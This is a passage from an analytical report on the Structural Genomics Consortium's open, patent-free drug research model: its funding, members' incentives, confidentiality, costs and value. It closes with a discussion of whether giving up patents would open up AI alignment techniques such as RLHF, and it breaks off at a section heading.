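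The remaining steps before a trial include manufacturing the drug to medical standards and longer safety studies in animals. Morgan says the target date for asking regulators to allow a trial is the third quarter of 2027. The CONNECT Consortium, a network of children's brain cancer specialists, has agreed to run the first two stages of trials if regulators approve.

M4K Pharma raised $2.5 million at the start and more than $3 million for the work before trials. Together that is about a fifth of the $27.5 million that donors have to cover in Morgan's model, although collaborators have replaced some of the cash with free work. So the project has shown that scientists and companies will help discover a drug that nobody will own. It hasn't yet tested the main objection, which is about who will pay for the large final trials.

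I found no close comparison that shows whether a patent would have made the work faster. ONC201, the first drug approved for a related group of tumours when they return after treatment, came from a conventional company, Oncoceutics. A child with DIPG first received it in June 2017, according to ChadTough Defeat DIPG, a charity that supported its development. This suggests commercial companies don't always ignore the disease. But ONC201 works differently and was already in trials in adults, so Oncoceutics didn't start from nothing. Ipsen and Incyte have also tested patented ALK2 inhibitors in people, for a rare disease in which muscle turns to bone. Those companies had far more money than M4K Pharma, and their drugs didn't have to reach the brain.

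Even the outcome of M4K2009 may not settle the question. In Morgan's model, a drug about to enter trials has a 15 per cent chance of approval, so M4K2009 will probably fail even if the business plan is sound. If it fails because blocking ALK2 doesn't help, that won't be evidence for or against working without patents. Failing to find a manufacturer after good trial results would be much stronger evidence against the plan.

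## What kept funders paying, and why did some leave?

Drug companies can use the SGC's results without funding it, because anyone can download the protein structures and order the probes. A company can let its rivals pay and still get most of the benefit, which economists call the free-rider problem. Even so, the number of member companies grew from one in 2004 to nine in 2014. By 2026 it had fallen to six, and only three of them were funding the SGC directly.

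### A worked example

Suppose ten companies are each deciding whether to pay €5 million towards a €50 million research programme. Each expects the full results to be worth €15 million to it. If one company stays out, the programme and the value of its results both shrink by a tenth. The table shows how that company fares if it joins and if it stays out, in millions of euros.

| | Value of the public results | Value of members' rights | Contribution | Net gain |
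|---|---|---|---|---|
| It joins, and members have no special rights | 15 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| It stays out while the other nine pay | 13.5 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
| It joins, and members' rights are worth 4 | 15 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Nobody pays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If members get no special rights, the company is €3.5 million better off staying out. The other nine can make the same calculation, and if they all stay out there is no programme. To prevent this, membership has to include something outsiders can't get that is worth more than €3.5 million over five years, or €700,000 a year.

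This may not be a very high threshold. Lee says a single university collaboration costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a company that replaced two or three of these a year with the SGC would roughly cover the difference.

If public funding depends on what companies pay, members' rights can be worth even less and still justify the fee. In about 2016, Arizona State University interviewed the SGC's director, managers, chief scientists and members for a study of the consortium. By their account, the SGC had set its membership fee to match a grant from the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry. If each company's €5 million brought in another €5 million of public money, a company that stayed out would reduce research funding by €10 million. In the example, it would lose results worth €3 million to it, so members' rights would need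 to be worth only €2 million to cover the rest of its fee.

### What the fee buys

The Structural Genomics Consortium now asks members for €5 million over five years, the same as in its 2020–2025 phase, though some accounts put the fee in that phase at €5.4 million. Three drug companies provided $13 million between 2007 and 2011, an average of about $4 million each, according to CenterWatch's *Takeda joins SGC, funds drug research*. Six companies then committed $50 million for the next phase, an average of about $8 million each. Arizona State University puts the fee for the phase after that at $7 million to $8 million. The current fee is therefore roughly a quarter lower than it was ten years ago, before adjusting for inflation. The SGC doesn't appear to have explained the cut.

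Members can nominate proteins for the SGC to work on, which is probably the most important benefit of membership. A company that stays out gets whatever the members chose, and those proteins may have nothing to do with its own research. But the SGC's managers decide which nominations to accept, and they try to satisfy as many members as they can.

Members can also join the SGC in making a probe, which lets their chemists learn which changes to the molecule worked and which didn't before anyone has written a paper. They can send their own scientists to work in the SGC's laboratories too. These rights are hard to price, but an outsider can't get the same experience by downloading the results.

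Each member has a seat on the board, which sets five-year goals and reviews them annually. Each also has places on the scientific committees, which review the SGC's work. At the time of the Arizona State University study, the laboratories' chief scientists also sat on the board. The SGC required its university laboratories to follow industry protocols so that companies could use the results in their own projects without redoing the experiments.

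Companies that supply a particular technology can become technology partners for €2 million, which gives them access to the SGC's proteins and expertise and the chance to collaborate. According to the SGC, two of its three current technology partners, Chemspace and Nuvisan, also have people on the board, although the advertised terms don't mention board seats.

The full fee excludes most small companies. Some asked to join on other terms, but the SGC refused because it wanted all members to pay the same. Start-ups therefore had little choice but to free-ride, though this cost the SGC little because they couldn't have paid anyway.

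Someone in each member company has to justify the fee to colleagues who know the results are free. The SGC has a contact in each company whose job includes explaining the benefits to senior managers. Some companies have asked for written reports of SGC scientists' visits to show management how active the collaboration was.

### Did members see results early?

Seeing results before competitors do would be an obvious reason to pay, but sources differ on whether members get early access. Arizona State University reports that members had access to results for 24 months before publication, a period the board had extended from 12 months. The Structural Genomics Consortium says its members get no advance knowledge of outputs.

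The two statements can't both be true of the same results. The SGC clearly released some of its early work in less than two years. The probe UNC0638 was released within 17 months of the start of the SGC's probe programme, and the paper on JQ1 came out within a year of that project's start. But both date from 2010, before the interviews. The 24 months could have been a maximum that the SGC rarely used, or it could have applied only to joint projects, where the partner company sees the data as it comes in. The interviewees included the SGC's director and several members, so they are unlikely to have invented an embargo.

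The 2026 screening terms are clearer and give members a head start of up to nine months. In the worked example, such a delay for non-members would reduce the €13.5 million that the free rider receives, making membership more attractive.

### Asking for help without telling rivals

Nominating a protein can also reveal a company's plans. If a company asks a public project to study an obscure protein linked to schizophrenia, its competitors learn that it is probably planning a schizophrenia drug, and they may start work on the same protein. The company could protect itself by nominating only proteins it doesn't much care about, but then it would have little reason to pay.

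*Open data partnerships between firms and universities* (Perkmann and Schildt, 2015) describes the SGC as a boundary organisation, meaning one that stands between two groups with different interests and helps them work together. Companies could disclose their research problems through the SGC as a trusted intermediary, an arrangement the paper calls mediated revealing.

The Arizona State University study shows how this worked in practice:

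1. Each company submitted its nominations privately. The other companies did not see them.
2. The SGC's managers combined the nominations, chose which to pursue and assigned companies to joint projects, with no more than two companies on any probe.
3. A project manager met each company alone every six to eight weeks, so the company could say things it didn't want its competitors to hear.
4. At meetings of all the companies, the SGC reported progress in anonymous or combined form. Everyone could see what the SGC was working on, but only its managers knew which company was involved in which project.

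The SGC took similar care with companies' compound collections. When it searched them, the academic scientists saw only the few structures relevant to a project.

The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) followed the same principle in a scheme that took nominations from the public. It told nominators that it might publish the gene, the disease area and whether they were a company, a charity or an academic, but nothing that would identify them.

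So the main secret is which member nominated a protein. Competitors learn early that someone is interested in the protein, because the SGC's policy is to announce each new project when it begins. If there are six members, a competitor that is one of them can rule itself out and guess among the other five. If only one of those five works on the relevant disease, the competitor won't need to guess. The protection is weaker when there are fewer members or when they specialise in different diseases. It generally ends when the SGC publishes a joint probe and credits the nominating company's chemists.

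Perkmann and Schildt based their explanation on a single consortium, so they couldn't test whether companies would have refused to join without these protections. The later interviews support their description of what the SGC did, but don't show how much companies would have paid for secrecy alone.

### Papers for academics, deliverables for companies

University scientists are often reluctant to spend years on a problem that a company has chosen. The SGC made such work more attractive by letting them pursue their own goals alongside the company's, which is the second mechanism Perkmann and Schildt identified and which they call enabling multiple goals. For example, a company may want a probe to find out whether a protein is worth a drug project, while a biologist may want the same probe to study how cells divide. Because nobody is filing a patent, the biologist can publish the results.

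Edwards described a similar balance to Donner. Academics and public funders respect papers, while companies want measurable results and worry that the scientists will drift from the plan. He called balancing these expectations the hardest part of his job. He thought that without companies, the scientists would tend to slow down and pursue the fascinating things they found along the way. He was also sure that many academics would refuse to collaborate if there were no public funders, because they would no longer believe the project served the public.

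The SGC hired scientists to carry out its programme instead of assembling professors who already had their own research plans. It could also choose projects without getting everyone to agree. This gave companies some assurance that the work they had paid for would get done, but it left the SGC's own scientists with less freedom than the outside academics who used its probes.

### Goals that funders could count

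The SGC raises money for one phase of about four or five years at a time and promises a set number of results. "If we don't meet our objectives, people lose their jobs," Edwards told Donner. In the second phase it promised 650 structures, including some difficult membrane proteins, and delivered 692 by Edwards's count, or 665 by a narrower one. The goals for the third phase were 200 structures and 30 chemical probes.

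A target like this can encourage scientists to produce easy or careless work. To limit this, the SGC counted a structure only if the protein was on the list agreed with funders and the structure met standards set in advance. A committee of independent academics judged the structures' quality. The two reviews for chemical probes serve the same purpose.

Counting results is particularly useful to funders because the final benefit takes so long to appear. Karina Fog of the Danish drug company Lundbeck said at a conference panel in May 2026 that if researchers are asking today whether a protein is a suitable target, any resulting drug won't reach the market for two decades (reported in Conradsen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2026, *When does open University-Industry collaboration deliver value for firms?*). A company can't wait two decades to decide whether to renew a five-year membership, but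 it can check whether it got the structures and probes it was promised.

Funders also seem to have cared about quality. RAND's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium* found that investors valued the reliability of the SGC's research and that many saw the SGC as a way to make new areas of science less risky. However, the SGC commissioned this evaluation, and it mostly records what stakeholders said they valued, so it may be too favorable, since people who have already decided to invest are likely to speak well of the investment.

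The SGC's fixed phases give every member a convenient time to leave. A company can decline to sign up for the next phase without breaking a commitment or explaining itself, and it keeps access to everything the SGC has released.

### Who joined and who left

The table shows the main changes in membership. The funder lists give only approximate dates for some of them, particularly for departures.

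| Phase | Joined | Left | Member companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2007 | GSK | None | 1 |
| 2007–2011 | Merck & Co., Novartis | None known | 3 |
| 2011–2015 | Eli Lilly, Pfizer, Takeda, AbbVie, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, Janssen | Merck & Co., Canadian Institutes of Health Research | 9 by 2014 |
| 2015–2020 | Merck KGaA; Merck & Co. rejoined | GSK, Eli Lilly | 8 in about 2016 |
| 2020–2025 | Bristol Myers Squibb, Genentech | AbbVie, Merck & Co., Novartis, Wellcome | 9 at one point |
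| From 2025 | Amgen, AstraZeneca, Novo Nordisk | Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, Genentech, Merck KGaA, Takeda, Genome Canada | 6 |

The largest increase came in the third phase. By the start of that phase, the SGC had released more than 1,300 structures, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *SGC provides funding of US$49m to support drug discovery*, and it had begun making probes. Boehringer Ingelheim joined in 2013 to work on protein structures and epigenetics, according to CPHI Online's *Boehringer Ingelheim to join Structural Genomics Consortium*. People interviewed by Arizona State University also thought the move into epigenetics had attracted companies.

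The most recent change in funders was almost as large. The Structural Genomics Consortium (2024) listed eight drug companies among its funders, but only Bristol Myers Squibb, Janssen and Pfizer were still members in April 2026. None of the organisations that launched the SGC in 2003 was on the 2026 list of members. Pfizer had been a member longest, since 2011.

Companies also pay differently now. Three fund the SGC directly, and if each pays the standard fee, their contributions will total €15 million over five years, compared with €45 million from nine companies in the previous phase. The other three contribute through the EU-backed LIGAND-AI project, whose budget the SGC shares with 17 other partners.

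### Why they left

None of the companies that left appears to have publicly explained why. They include GSK, the first to join, and Merck & Co., which left, rejoined and left again. Companies often reorganise their research or change which diseases they work on, and either could have led these companies to stop paying even if they were satisfied with the SGC.

Some companies may also have left because they could free ride. After several years, a company would know how the SGC worked and have good contacts in its laboratories, and it could keep using the results without paying. Some former members did stay in touch. UIDP's *Open Science in Cross-Sector Partnerships* (2023), an article by a network of universities and companies, named GSK and Novartis among the SGC's industry partners after both had stopped being members. But free riding was possible from the beginning, so it can't easily explain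 why nine companies were paying in 2014 and fewer were in 2026. Something else must have changed, such as the value of membership, the companies' budgets or the research on offer.

Slightly more is known about the public funders. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research resigned in about 2014 but continued to fund some of the SGC's projects. The SGC's first Swedish laboratory closed for lack of government funding, according to Arizona State University, though the SGC later had a laboratory at the Karolinska Institute again. Wellcome, the largest funder at the launch, was still a member in about 2016. The SGC later described Wellcome on its funders' page but did not list it among the organisations providing money. Its reason for leaving does not seem to be public.

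Edwards told Donner in 2014 that keeping public funding was a "humongous challenge". Governments asked why the SGC needed them if companies saw value in it, and companies asked why they should pay for basic science. The governments' question gets harder to answer as the SGC becomes more successful with industry. At the 2026 panel, Ammon Salter of Warwick Business School described a related danger of open collaborations in general, that companies use the language of openness to get public subsidies for research they would have had to do anyway. He called this "innovation theatre" and did not accuse the SGC of it.

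The SGC still receives public money. The Structural Genomics Consortium (2026) also lists the Canada Foundation for Innovation and São Paulo's state research foundation among the supporters of its Target 2035 projects. But project grants usually pay for work the funder has already approved, so they give the SGC less freedom than membership does to decide what to do next.

### From structures to probes to data

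The SGC has had to change its product to keep companies interested. A company that wanted protein structures in 2005 might not pay for more of them in 2015, especially once the SGC had solved the ones the company needed most.

Chemistry came into the SGC through the structures programme. Edwards told Donner that by 2004 the SGC already wanted to make inhibitors, but its funders were paying only for structures. Its scientists had found that a protein was more likely to crystallize with a small molecule attached, and they used this to argue for building collections of small molecules, which they could later search for probes. GSK then agreed to help make probes and release them. People interviewed by Arizona State University said that GSK had proposed the idea. Both accounts could be true, since the SGC may have been preparing for this work but needed a company to suggest and support it.

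Between its work on probes and its more recent work on data, the SGC also developed tests using patients' cells, according to its July 2025 slides. Edwards had noticed that academics and companies took up a probe much faster after doctors had tried it on patients' samples.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, arrived after most of these changes. In a 2020 prediction contest, its best models were competitive with structures from experiments. In 2021 DeepMind and a European research institute released a free database of predictions for nearly all human proteins, and later expanded it to hundreds of millions of proteins from many species.

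This greatly reduced the value of the SGC's original product. In 2010 a company might have spent $150,000 to get the structure of a human protein. It can now download a prediction in seconds, and that is good enough for many purposes. If the SGC were still asking companies to pay for several hundred basic structures, it would have trouble finding members.

Experimental structures still matter, especially those that show a drug-like molecule bound to the protein, because the protein's binding pocket can change shape when a molecule enters it. The 2021 predictions showed proteins without drugs attached. AlphaFold 3 added small molecules in 2024, but chemists still use experiments to check predictions before working for months on a compound.

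AlphaFold can't explain why the SGC moved from structures to probes, because that move began more than ten years earlier. It probably did influence the move to data, because it showed how valuable a large, consistent and open collection of results could be. The SGC says it has produced about a tenth of the world's human protein structures, so its own work was part of AlphaFold's training data. It now describes AIRCHECK as a "Protein Data Bank for ligands". (A ligand is a molecule that binds to a protein.)

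The new product, a machine-learning dataset, changes the free-rider problem and may make it worse. A structure or a probe is most useful to the company that wanted that protein, so the right to nominate it is worth paying for. The dataset is valuable mainly because it covers thousands of proteins, and a company can train a model on it without nominating any of them. Outsiders who contribute a protein for screening also receive confirmed hits without paying the membership fee, and those hits are close to what members used to pay for.

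Members can still influence which proteins and screening methods the SGC uses, collaborate on turning hits into better molecules, and see some results early. It is too soon to know whether these advantages will be enough, since the first full phase devoted to data has only just begun.

### Do companies keep the best projects for themselves?

Kristian Strømgaard, a chemical biologist at the University of Copenhagen, raised a different objection at the May 2026 panel. In his experience, companies tend to close projects to outsiders when they find them exciting. The projects that stay open are often of medium priority, and the company may gradually lose interest in them.

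Conradsen and colleagues don't record a direct reply, but two other speakers gave reasons why a medium-priority project might still be worth a company's money. Fog said open research can help a company decide earlier whether to pursue a protein. She added that companies have a lot of unpublished knowledge, including failed experiments, and can share more of it than people assume. Karin Hultman of the Novo Nordisk Foundation said open projects work best on problems that several companies need to solve and none can solve alone. In the programmes she knew, companies had become more willing over time to bring their own problems.

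The SGC's history partly supports Strømgaard. Arizona State University concluded that companies would pay for shared research only if it didn't interfere with the areas they wanted to keep for themselves. The less popular proteins the SGC studies are often ones that companies consider too risky to study alone. GSK's work on BET proteins is a partial exception, since GSK helped the SGC start the JQ1 project while keeping the rights to its own drug.

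So a company doesn't always have to close off a whole field to protect its best project. But GSK is only one example, and the confidentiality that makes companies comfortable nominating proteins also makes Strømgaard's claim hard to test. To find out whether members nominate their best or second-best ideas, a researcher would have to compare each company's nominations with its internal priorities, and neither is public.

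## Was it worth the money, and who gained?

Governments and charities paid for most of the SGC's first eight years, so they have as much reason as the companies to ask whether it was worth the money. The SGC has produced a lot, but nobody appears to have compared its output with what the same money would have bought elsewhere.

### What it cost

The SGC doesn't seem to have published its total spending. The amounts below are what funders announced or what members paid in each phase. The company figure for 2015 to 2020 comes from *Affordable drugs, faster* (2018), a C&I magazine article, which reports that nine companies each contributed more than €5 million.

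| Phase | Total | Cash from companies | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | C$115 million | C$7.5 million | 7% |
| 2007–2011 | $105 million | $13 million | 12% |
| 2011–2015 | Unclear | About $50 million | Most of the new money |
| 2015–2020 | Unclear | More than €45 million | Unclear |
| 2020–2025 | Unclear | About €45 million | Unclear |

Companies supplied roughly 9 per cent of the SGC's funding of about C$220 million over its first two phases. Adding companies' later payments brings total funding to around US$350 million, excluding all public and charitable money since 2011. UIDP links more than $400 million of early-stage research projects to the SGC. That figure may be near the true total, though it could include projects that partners paid for themselves.

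The cash figures leave out in-kind contributions, such as the staff companies lent to the probe programme and the overheads universities had to cover.

### The 2014 evaluation

The fullest evaluation of the SGC is one it commissioned from RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and Canada's Institute on Governance. The evaluators used several methods, including interviews with people from the companies. RAND concluded that the SGC was a viable model for drug discovery and that investors liked it partly for its efficiency. Many of the people consulted cited the speed of the research as a reason to invest, and a clear majority of interviewees welcomed open access. RAND also thought the mix of public and private money had kept the SGC innovative.

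This is good evidence about the SGC's reputation but weaker evidence about its research, since a funder who calls the results reproducible may not have tried to reproduce them.

The evaluators also counted the SGC's results up to 2013. *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships* (de Vrueh and Crommelin, 2017) summarises their count: 1,195 protein structures, 17 chemical probes and other compounds, 98 antibodies and 452 peer-reviewed papers. The SGC had also collaborated with more than 500 scientists and trained over 300 people. De Vrueh works for Lygature, a Dutch organisation that manages public-private partnerships, so he has a stake in such partnerships generally but no obvious stake in the SGC.

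The economic figures are much shakier. Investors put $15 million into Tensha, the company developing a relative of the probe JQ1, but this shows only that they hoped for a benefit. Another spin-out, 1DegreeBio, estimated that helping researchers find antibodies that work could save $1 billion in research costs, but it was estimating its own potential. The evaluators, after making several assumptions, put the revenue from products related to the SGC at more than C$60 million. Even if that is right, it is revenue, not profit, and only about a quarter of what the first two phases cost.

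De Vrueh and Crommelin give budgets and paper counts for two other partnerships, which allow a crude comparison.

| Partnership | Money | Papers | Money per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGC | C$220 million (to mid-2011) | 452 (to 2013) | About €330,000 |
| Top Institute Pharma, Netherlands | €274 million | Almost 750 | About €365,000 |
| First nine projects of the Innovative Medicines Initiative | More than €200 million | More than 550 | About €360,000 |

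The SGC's figure leaves out its spending from mid-2011 to 2013. Including that spending would probably bring the figure level with the others or slightly above them. So if the SGC's purpose were to publish papers, it would look like a fairly ordinary research programme. Edwards more or less accepted this, telling Donner that a dozen top scientists given the same money would have published good papers too.

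In his view, the real benefit was that the SGC also gave away tools, including more than 1,500 samples of its probes in 2013 alone, and worked on proteins for which funding would otherwise have been hard to get. Paper counts leave out most of this, because a structure can go straight into the public archive without a paper, and other laboratories write most of the papers that use a probe.

### Were the structures any use?

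The best-known attack on structural genomics came from Gregory Petsko, an American structural biologist, who was criticising the US government's Protein Structure Initiative (PSI) rather than the SGC. He thought the PSI's $60 million a year was wasted because it could have paid for 100 to 200 ordinary grants to scientists with a specific idea to test. By the same arithmetic, the public and charitable money in the SGC's first phase, about US$22 million a year, could have paid for roughly 35 to 75 such grants.

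The PSI mainly sought structures from a wide range of protein families. Proteins with similar sequences usually fold in similar ways, so one structure from a family lets researchers estimate the shapes of the rest. In the PSI's second phase, its four largest centres had to devote 70 per cent of their effort to covering as many families as possible, 15 per cent to proteins of medical interest, and 15 per cent to proteins nominated by outside researchers. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which ran the programme, put the yearly cost of those four centres at about $40 million, out of $65 million for the whole programme, correcting an earlier figure of $85 million (NIGMS, 2007). The PSI ended in 2015, after spending $764 million.

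The most careful comparison of costs is by Chandonia and Brenner (2006), in *The Impact of Structural Genomics*. They worked at one of the PSI's centres, but their results don't all favour it.

| | Ordinary laboratories | PSI centres, 2000 to early 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per structure | $250,000–$300,000 | $211,000 |
| Cost per structure with little similarity to any earlier one | $532,000–$1.9 million | $364,000 |
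| Cost per new protein family | $1.5 million–$5.5 million | $1.0 million |
| Share of structures that opened up a new family | 5% | 20% |

The centres' costs were falling. In the final year of the study, a structure cost them $138,000 on average, and $67,000 at the most productive centre. That was 46 to 59 per cent of an ordinary laboratory's cost, or 66 to 85 per cent after Chandonia and Brenner adjusted for the centres' tendency to solve smaller and simpler proteins. The best traditional laboratories could match the centres. Thomas Steitz's group spent about $166,000 per structure, though it worked on enormous ones such as a large part of the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins.

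Other scientists also cited the papers from structural genomics less often. Chandonia and Brenner took 104 structures from structural genomics centres around the world and 104 from ordinary laboratories, all from the same year. The typical (median) structure from a centre had 4 citations, compared with 11.5 for one from an ordinary laboratory. The centres had never published a paper on 34 of their 104 structures. Overall, the cost per citation was about the same for both groups. Petsko's complaint seems too harsh but not baseless, since the centres were good at finding new kinds of protein but less good at finding ones that many biologists were waiting for.

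The SGC's target list was meant to avoid that problem. It contained about 2,000 human proteins, many linked to disease, and 400 from human parasites, according to *International consortium encourages collaboration*, an article from the international crystallographers' union (IUCr). The SGC's funders had chosen the proteins, and novelty was not the main consideration. A company trying to block one kinase also wants to see the structures of its relatives, so that its chemists can avoid blocking those too. Those relatives would add almost nothing to the PSI's count of new families. A published reply to Petsko defended the PSI but urged it to serve biologists' needs better, and named the SGC as one of the projects with the right spirit.

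The SGC also doesn't seem to have paid much extra for human proteins, even though they are harder to work with. In 2006 it was producing about 170 structures a year, according to European Pharmaceutical Review, at a cost of US$125,000 each, slightly below the PSI's recent average. Dividing whole budgets by the number of structures gives higher figures for both. The SGC's first phase comes to about US$204,000 per structure, using Edwards's total of 465, and the PSI comes to between US$245,000 and US$310,000, depending on which published budget is right.

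So the SGC has a good answer to the charge that it solved structures nobody had asked for, but it's less certain that people then used them. The list had 2,000 human proteins, so funders didn't have to be very selective, and the scientists could deliver whichever ones crystallized. A citation study like Chandonia and Brenner's would help show how much the structures were used, but nobody seems to have done one for the SGC alone.

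AlphaFold has since made the argument harder to settle, because even structures that few people cited helped to train it. For that purpose, the variety of the PSI's structures may have been more useful than the medical relevance of the SGC's. In 2006, well before AlphaFold, Chandonia and Brenner had predicted that the structures would be worth more together than individually.

### Did the public subsidise drug companies?

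Edwards told Donner that some academics had initially accused the SGC of "doing industry's business with the public purse". The suspicion was reasonable, because companies were helping to choose the proteins and paying less than a tenth of the cost. Ammon Salter's warning about "innovation theatre", meaning subsidies for research that companies would have done anyway, is a more precise version of the charge.

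If a company and a government each pay €5 million for €10 million of open research, what the government gets depends on what the company would have done without the government's money.

| What the company would have done alone | New research | What the government's €5 million achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €10 million | All of the research happens and is public |
| Half of the work, in secret | €5 million | Half of the research is new, and the company's half becomes public |
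| All of the work, in secret | None | The results become public, and the company saves €5 million |

Salter's warning applies to the last row. Even in that case the public gains something, because results that would have stayed in a company's files become available to everyone. That could be worth paying for if other companies would otherwise repeat the work, but it would be poor value if the company was going to publish within a year or two anyway.

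Some of the SGC's early structures probably belong in the last row, because companies had already solved at least three of the proteins the Oxford laboratory worked on. The later probes for little-studied proteins are closer to the first row, since companies mostly considered such proteins too risky to study alone. Companies were also paying much more by then. The subsidy criticism therefore fits the first phase best, although only the companies know what they would have done without the SGC.

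A related complaint is that large companies are best placed to use open results. Conradsen and colleagues point out that big research-based firms have the staff to use them, while start-ups often need exclusive rights or a head start to survive. They add that researchers have rarely tested whether companies get enough value from open collaborations, or whether the benefits go mainly to firms that were already best placed.

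SGC members can now see screening results months before outsiders. The usual claim that the SGC's backers "don't enjoy better access to the science", as University of Toronto Magazine's *A Better Path to Drug Discovery* puts it, is true of structures in a public archive but not of these results.

Small companies have still benefited from the SGC's open work. They sponsored most of the early trials of BET inhibitors, and CellCentric developed its cancer drug from an SGC probe. Simon Ward of Cardiff University told C&I that he had used the SGC's information to start a drug project for fragile X syndrome, an incurable genetic disorder. But large companies often end up with the drugs, as Roche did when it bought Tensha. Investors in the smaller companies presumably profited from such sales too. A count of the SGC's users by company size would be better evidence than these examples, but none seems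 to exist.

Patients have gained the least so far, since no approved drug clearly came from an SGC probe. Chas Bountra, an Oxford scientist who used to work at GSK, hoped that pooling early research would make new drugs more affordable, but the no-patent rule can't guarantee this. According to C&I, the SGC regards it as "hitting the jackpot" when its data lead a company like GSK or AstraZeneca to start a private drug programme. The company can charge what it likes for any resulting drug, so taxpayers may pay twice, first for the early research and then for the medicine. The same is true of most publicly funded medical research, though, so this is more an objection to how countries price drugs than to the SGC.

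### What would have happened without it?

JQ1 shows why it is hard to say whether the SGC was worth the money. GSK published its own BET inhibitor at the same time, so even without the SGC, scientists would have learned in 2010 that a small molecule could block BET proteins. But GSK might have shared its compound more slowly or with fewer people. In this case the SGC probably contributed faster and wider access, which is worth less than everything that followed from JQ1.

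Other groups are less likely to have made tools for neglected proteins if the SGC hadn't. But fewer scientists may want these tools, so the SGC's work on them can have little effect even when nobody else would have done it.

According to de Vrueh and Crommelin, RAND's evaluators saw the difficulty of tracing results back to the SGC as a key limitation of their analysis. The problem is common to such partnerships. At workshops about two others, experts judged 9 of 10 proposed measures of output practical to collect, but only 2 of 12 measures of longer-term results. Edwards told Donner in 2014 that there were no good measures for comparing partnerships, and predicted that closer scrutiny would favour open access. Twelve years later, the SGC still describes its record largely in counts, such as more than 500 partnerships and over 100 papers a year.

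Salter suggested evaluating open collaborations like any other policy, by tracking projects that funders considered and rejected, and by comparing each scheme with others that cost about the same. The SGC would suit the first approach, because its managers have turned down nominations and its scientists have failed to crystallize many of the proteins they tried.

Suppose a researcher took 200 proteins whose structures the SGC had solved and 200 similar ones whose structures it had tried and failed to solve. Ten years later, companies have drug projects on 40 of the first group and 30 of the second. The SGC could then claim credit for about 10 of the 40 projects. Even this might be too generous, because a protein that crystallizes easily may also be easier to make drugs for. Comparing close relatives within the same protein family would reduce this problem, but nobody appears to have tried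 it.

Some benefits wouldn't show up in such a study. Karin Hultman of the Novo Nordisk Foundation suggested asking whether negative results had influenced companies' decisions about what not to pursue. A company that drops a useless target early may save a lot of money but leave no patent or trial behind. Outsiders would have to rely on companies to report these decisions, and a company that wants the public funding to continue has a reason to overstate the benefits.

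Salter was most interested in the effect on young scientists. He said that if open collaborations attracted the best people early and changed how they worked for the rest of their careers, he wouldn't care about anything else. RAND counted more than 300 people trained, but that doesn't show whether this happened. An evaluator would need to find out whether those people went on to share more of their work than scientists who trained elsewhere.

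## Would giving up patents open up alignment techniques?

Giving up patents would probably do little to open up alignment techniques. The leading AI companies seem to hold almost no patents on these techniques, so they would lose little by promising not to file any. They mostly keep techniques from rivals by not disclosing how they train their models, and a no-patent rule wouldn't change that. A duty to publish would be the closest working equivalent of the SGC's rule, though patents could start to matter if companies accepted that duty.

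### What plays the part of the molecule?

At the May 2026 panel, Ammon Salter pointed out that most of the open collaborations under discussion came from the drug industry, where a company can share much of the biology because it can still patent the molecule. According to Conradsen and colleagues, he thought this division would not carry over easily to other industries. The division depends on appropriability, which is how much of the gains from its research a firm can keep, and how it keeps them. A patent on a molecule protects a drug company well even though anyone can look up the formula.

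The trained model is AI's closest equivalent to the molecule. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models but don't release the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. So a company could publish an alignment technique and still sell access to its model, much as a drug company can publish a protein's structure and still sell a pill.

A drug company can patent its molecule, but an AI company has no similar protection against a rival that learns how to build an equally good model. It therefore has a reason to hide anything that would help a rival, including its alignment training. If it published its techniques, it would also lose its advantage faster than a drug company does. A drug company that learns from an SGC probe that a protein matters in a disease still has years of chemistry and trials ahead, while an AI company could try a rival's published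 technique in its next training run.

Alignment work is also hard to separate from product development. Three of the other panellists, Karin Hultman, Karina Fog and Markus Koester of Boehringer Ingelheim, warned that open collaboration can become a liability for a company when the line between open and private work is unclear. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is both alignment work and product development. In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second predicts people will prefer.

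DeepMind and OpenAI did some of the founding work on RLHF together. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (2017) credits three DeepMind researchers and three from OpenAI, and argues that safety research "needs to be open and collaborative". OpenAI later used RLHF to make ChatGPT from a program that continues text, so a technique that two rivals had published as safety research helped the product sell.

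Companies find it easier to share what they don't sell. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that drug companies are paying for open AI models that predict protein structures, because they don't want to depend on Google. The drug companies use these models as research tools. An AI company might see alignment techniques the same way if it competed only on its models' capabilities, but customers also care whether a model follows instructions and tells the truth.

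### How AI companies keep the gains

The table lists the main ways a company could profit from an alignment technique without losing it to rivals, and shows which of these each rule would remove.

| Means | How it works | No-patent rule | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Rivals need permission to use the technique, even if they invent it independently | Removes it | No effect |
| Secrecy | Rivals don't know the technique, or lack the data and settings that make it work | No effect | Removes it, if the duty covers data and settings |
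| Terms of use | Customers may not train competing models on the model's answers | No effect | No effect |
| Computing power | Few organisations can apply the technique to a very large model | No effect | No effect |
| Staff | The people who know how to make it work stay with the company | No effect | Weakens it |
| Lead time | The company benefits until rivals catch up | No effect | Shortens it |

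Terms of use matter because a rival can copy some of a model's good behaviour by training another model on its answers, without knowing how the developer produced that behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid this. Universities and small companies lack the computing power to use some techniques at full scale, but the need for computing power is little protection against the other leading AI companies, which are the rivals that matter most.

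Staff take knowledge with them when they leave. Two of the three OpenAI researchers in the 2017 collaboration, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later helped found Anthropic. Fortune (2026) cites figures from Zeki, a talent-tracking firm, showing that 25 per cent of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. DeepMind has tried to slow this down. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that keep some departing staff out of the industry for up to a year. Noncompete clauses are generally void in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, so know-how probably spreads faster there regardless of what the companies publish.

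### What the companies have patented

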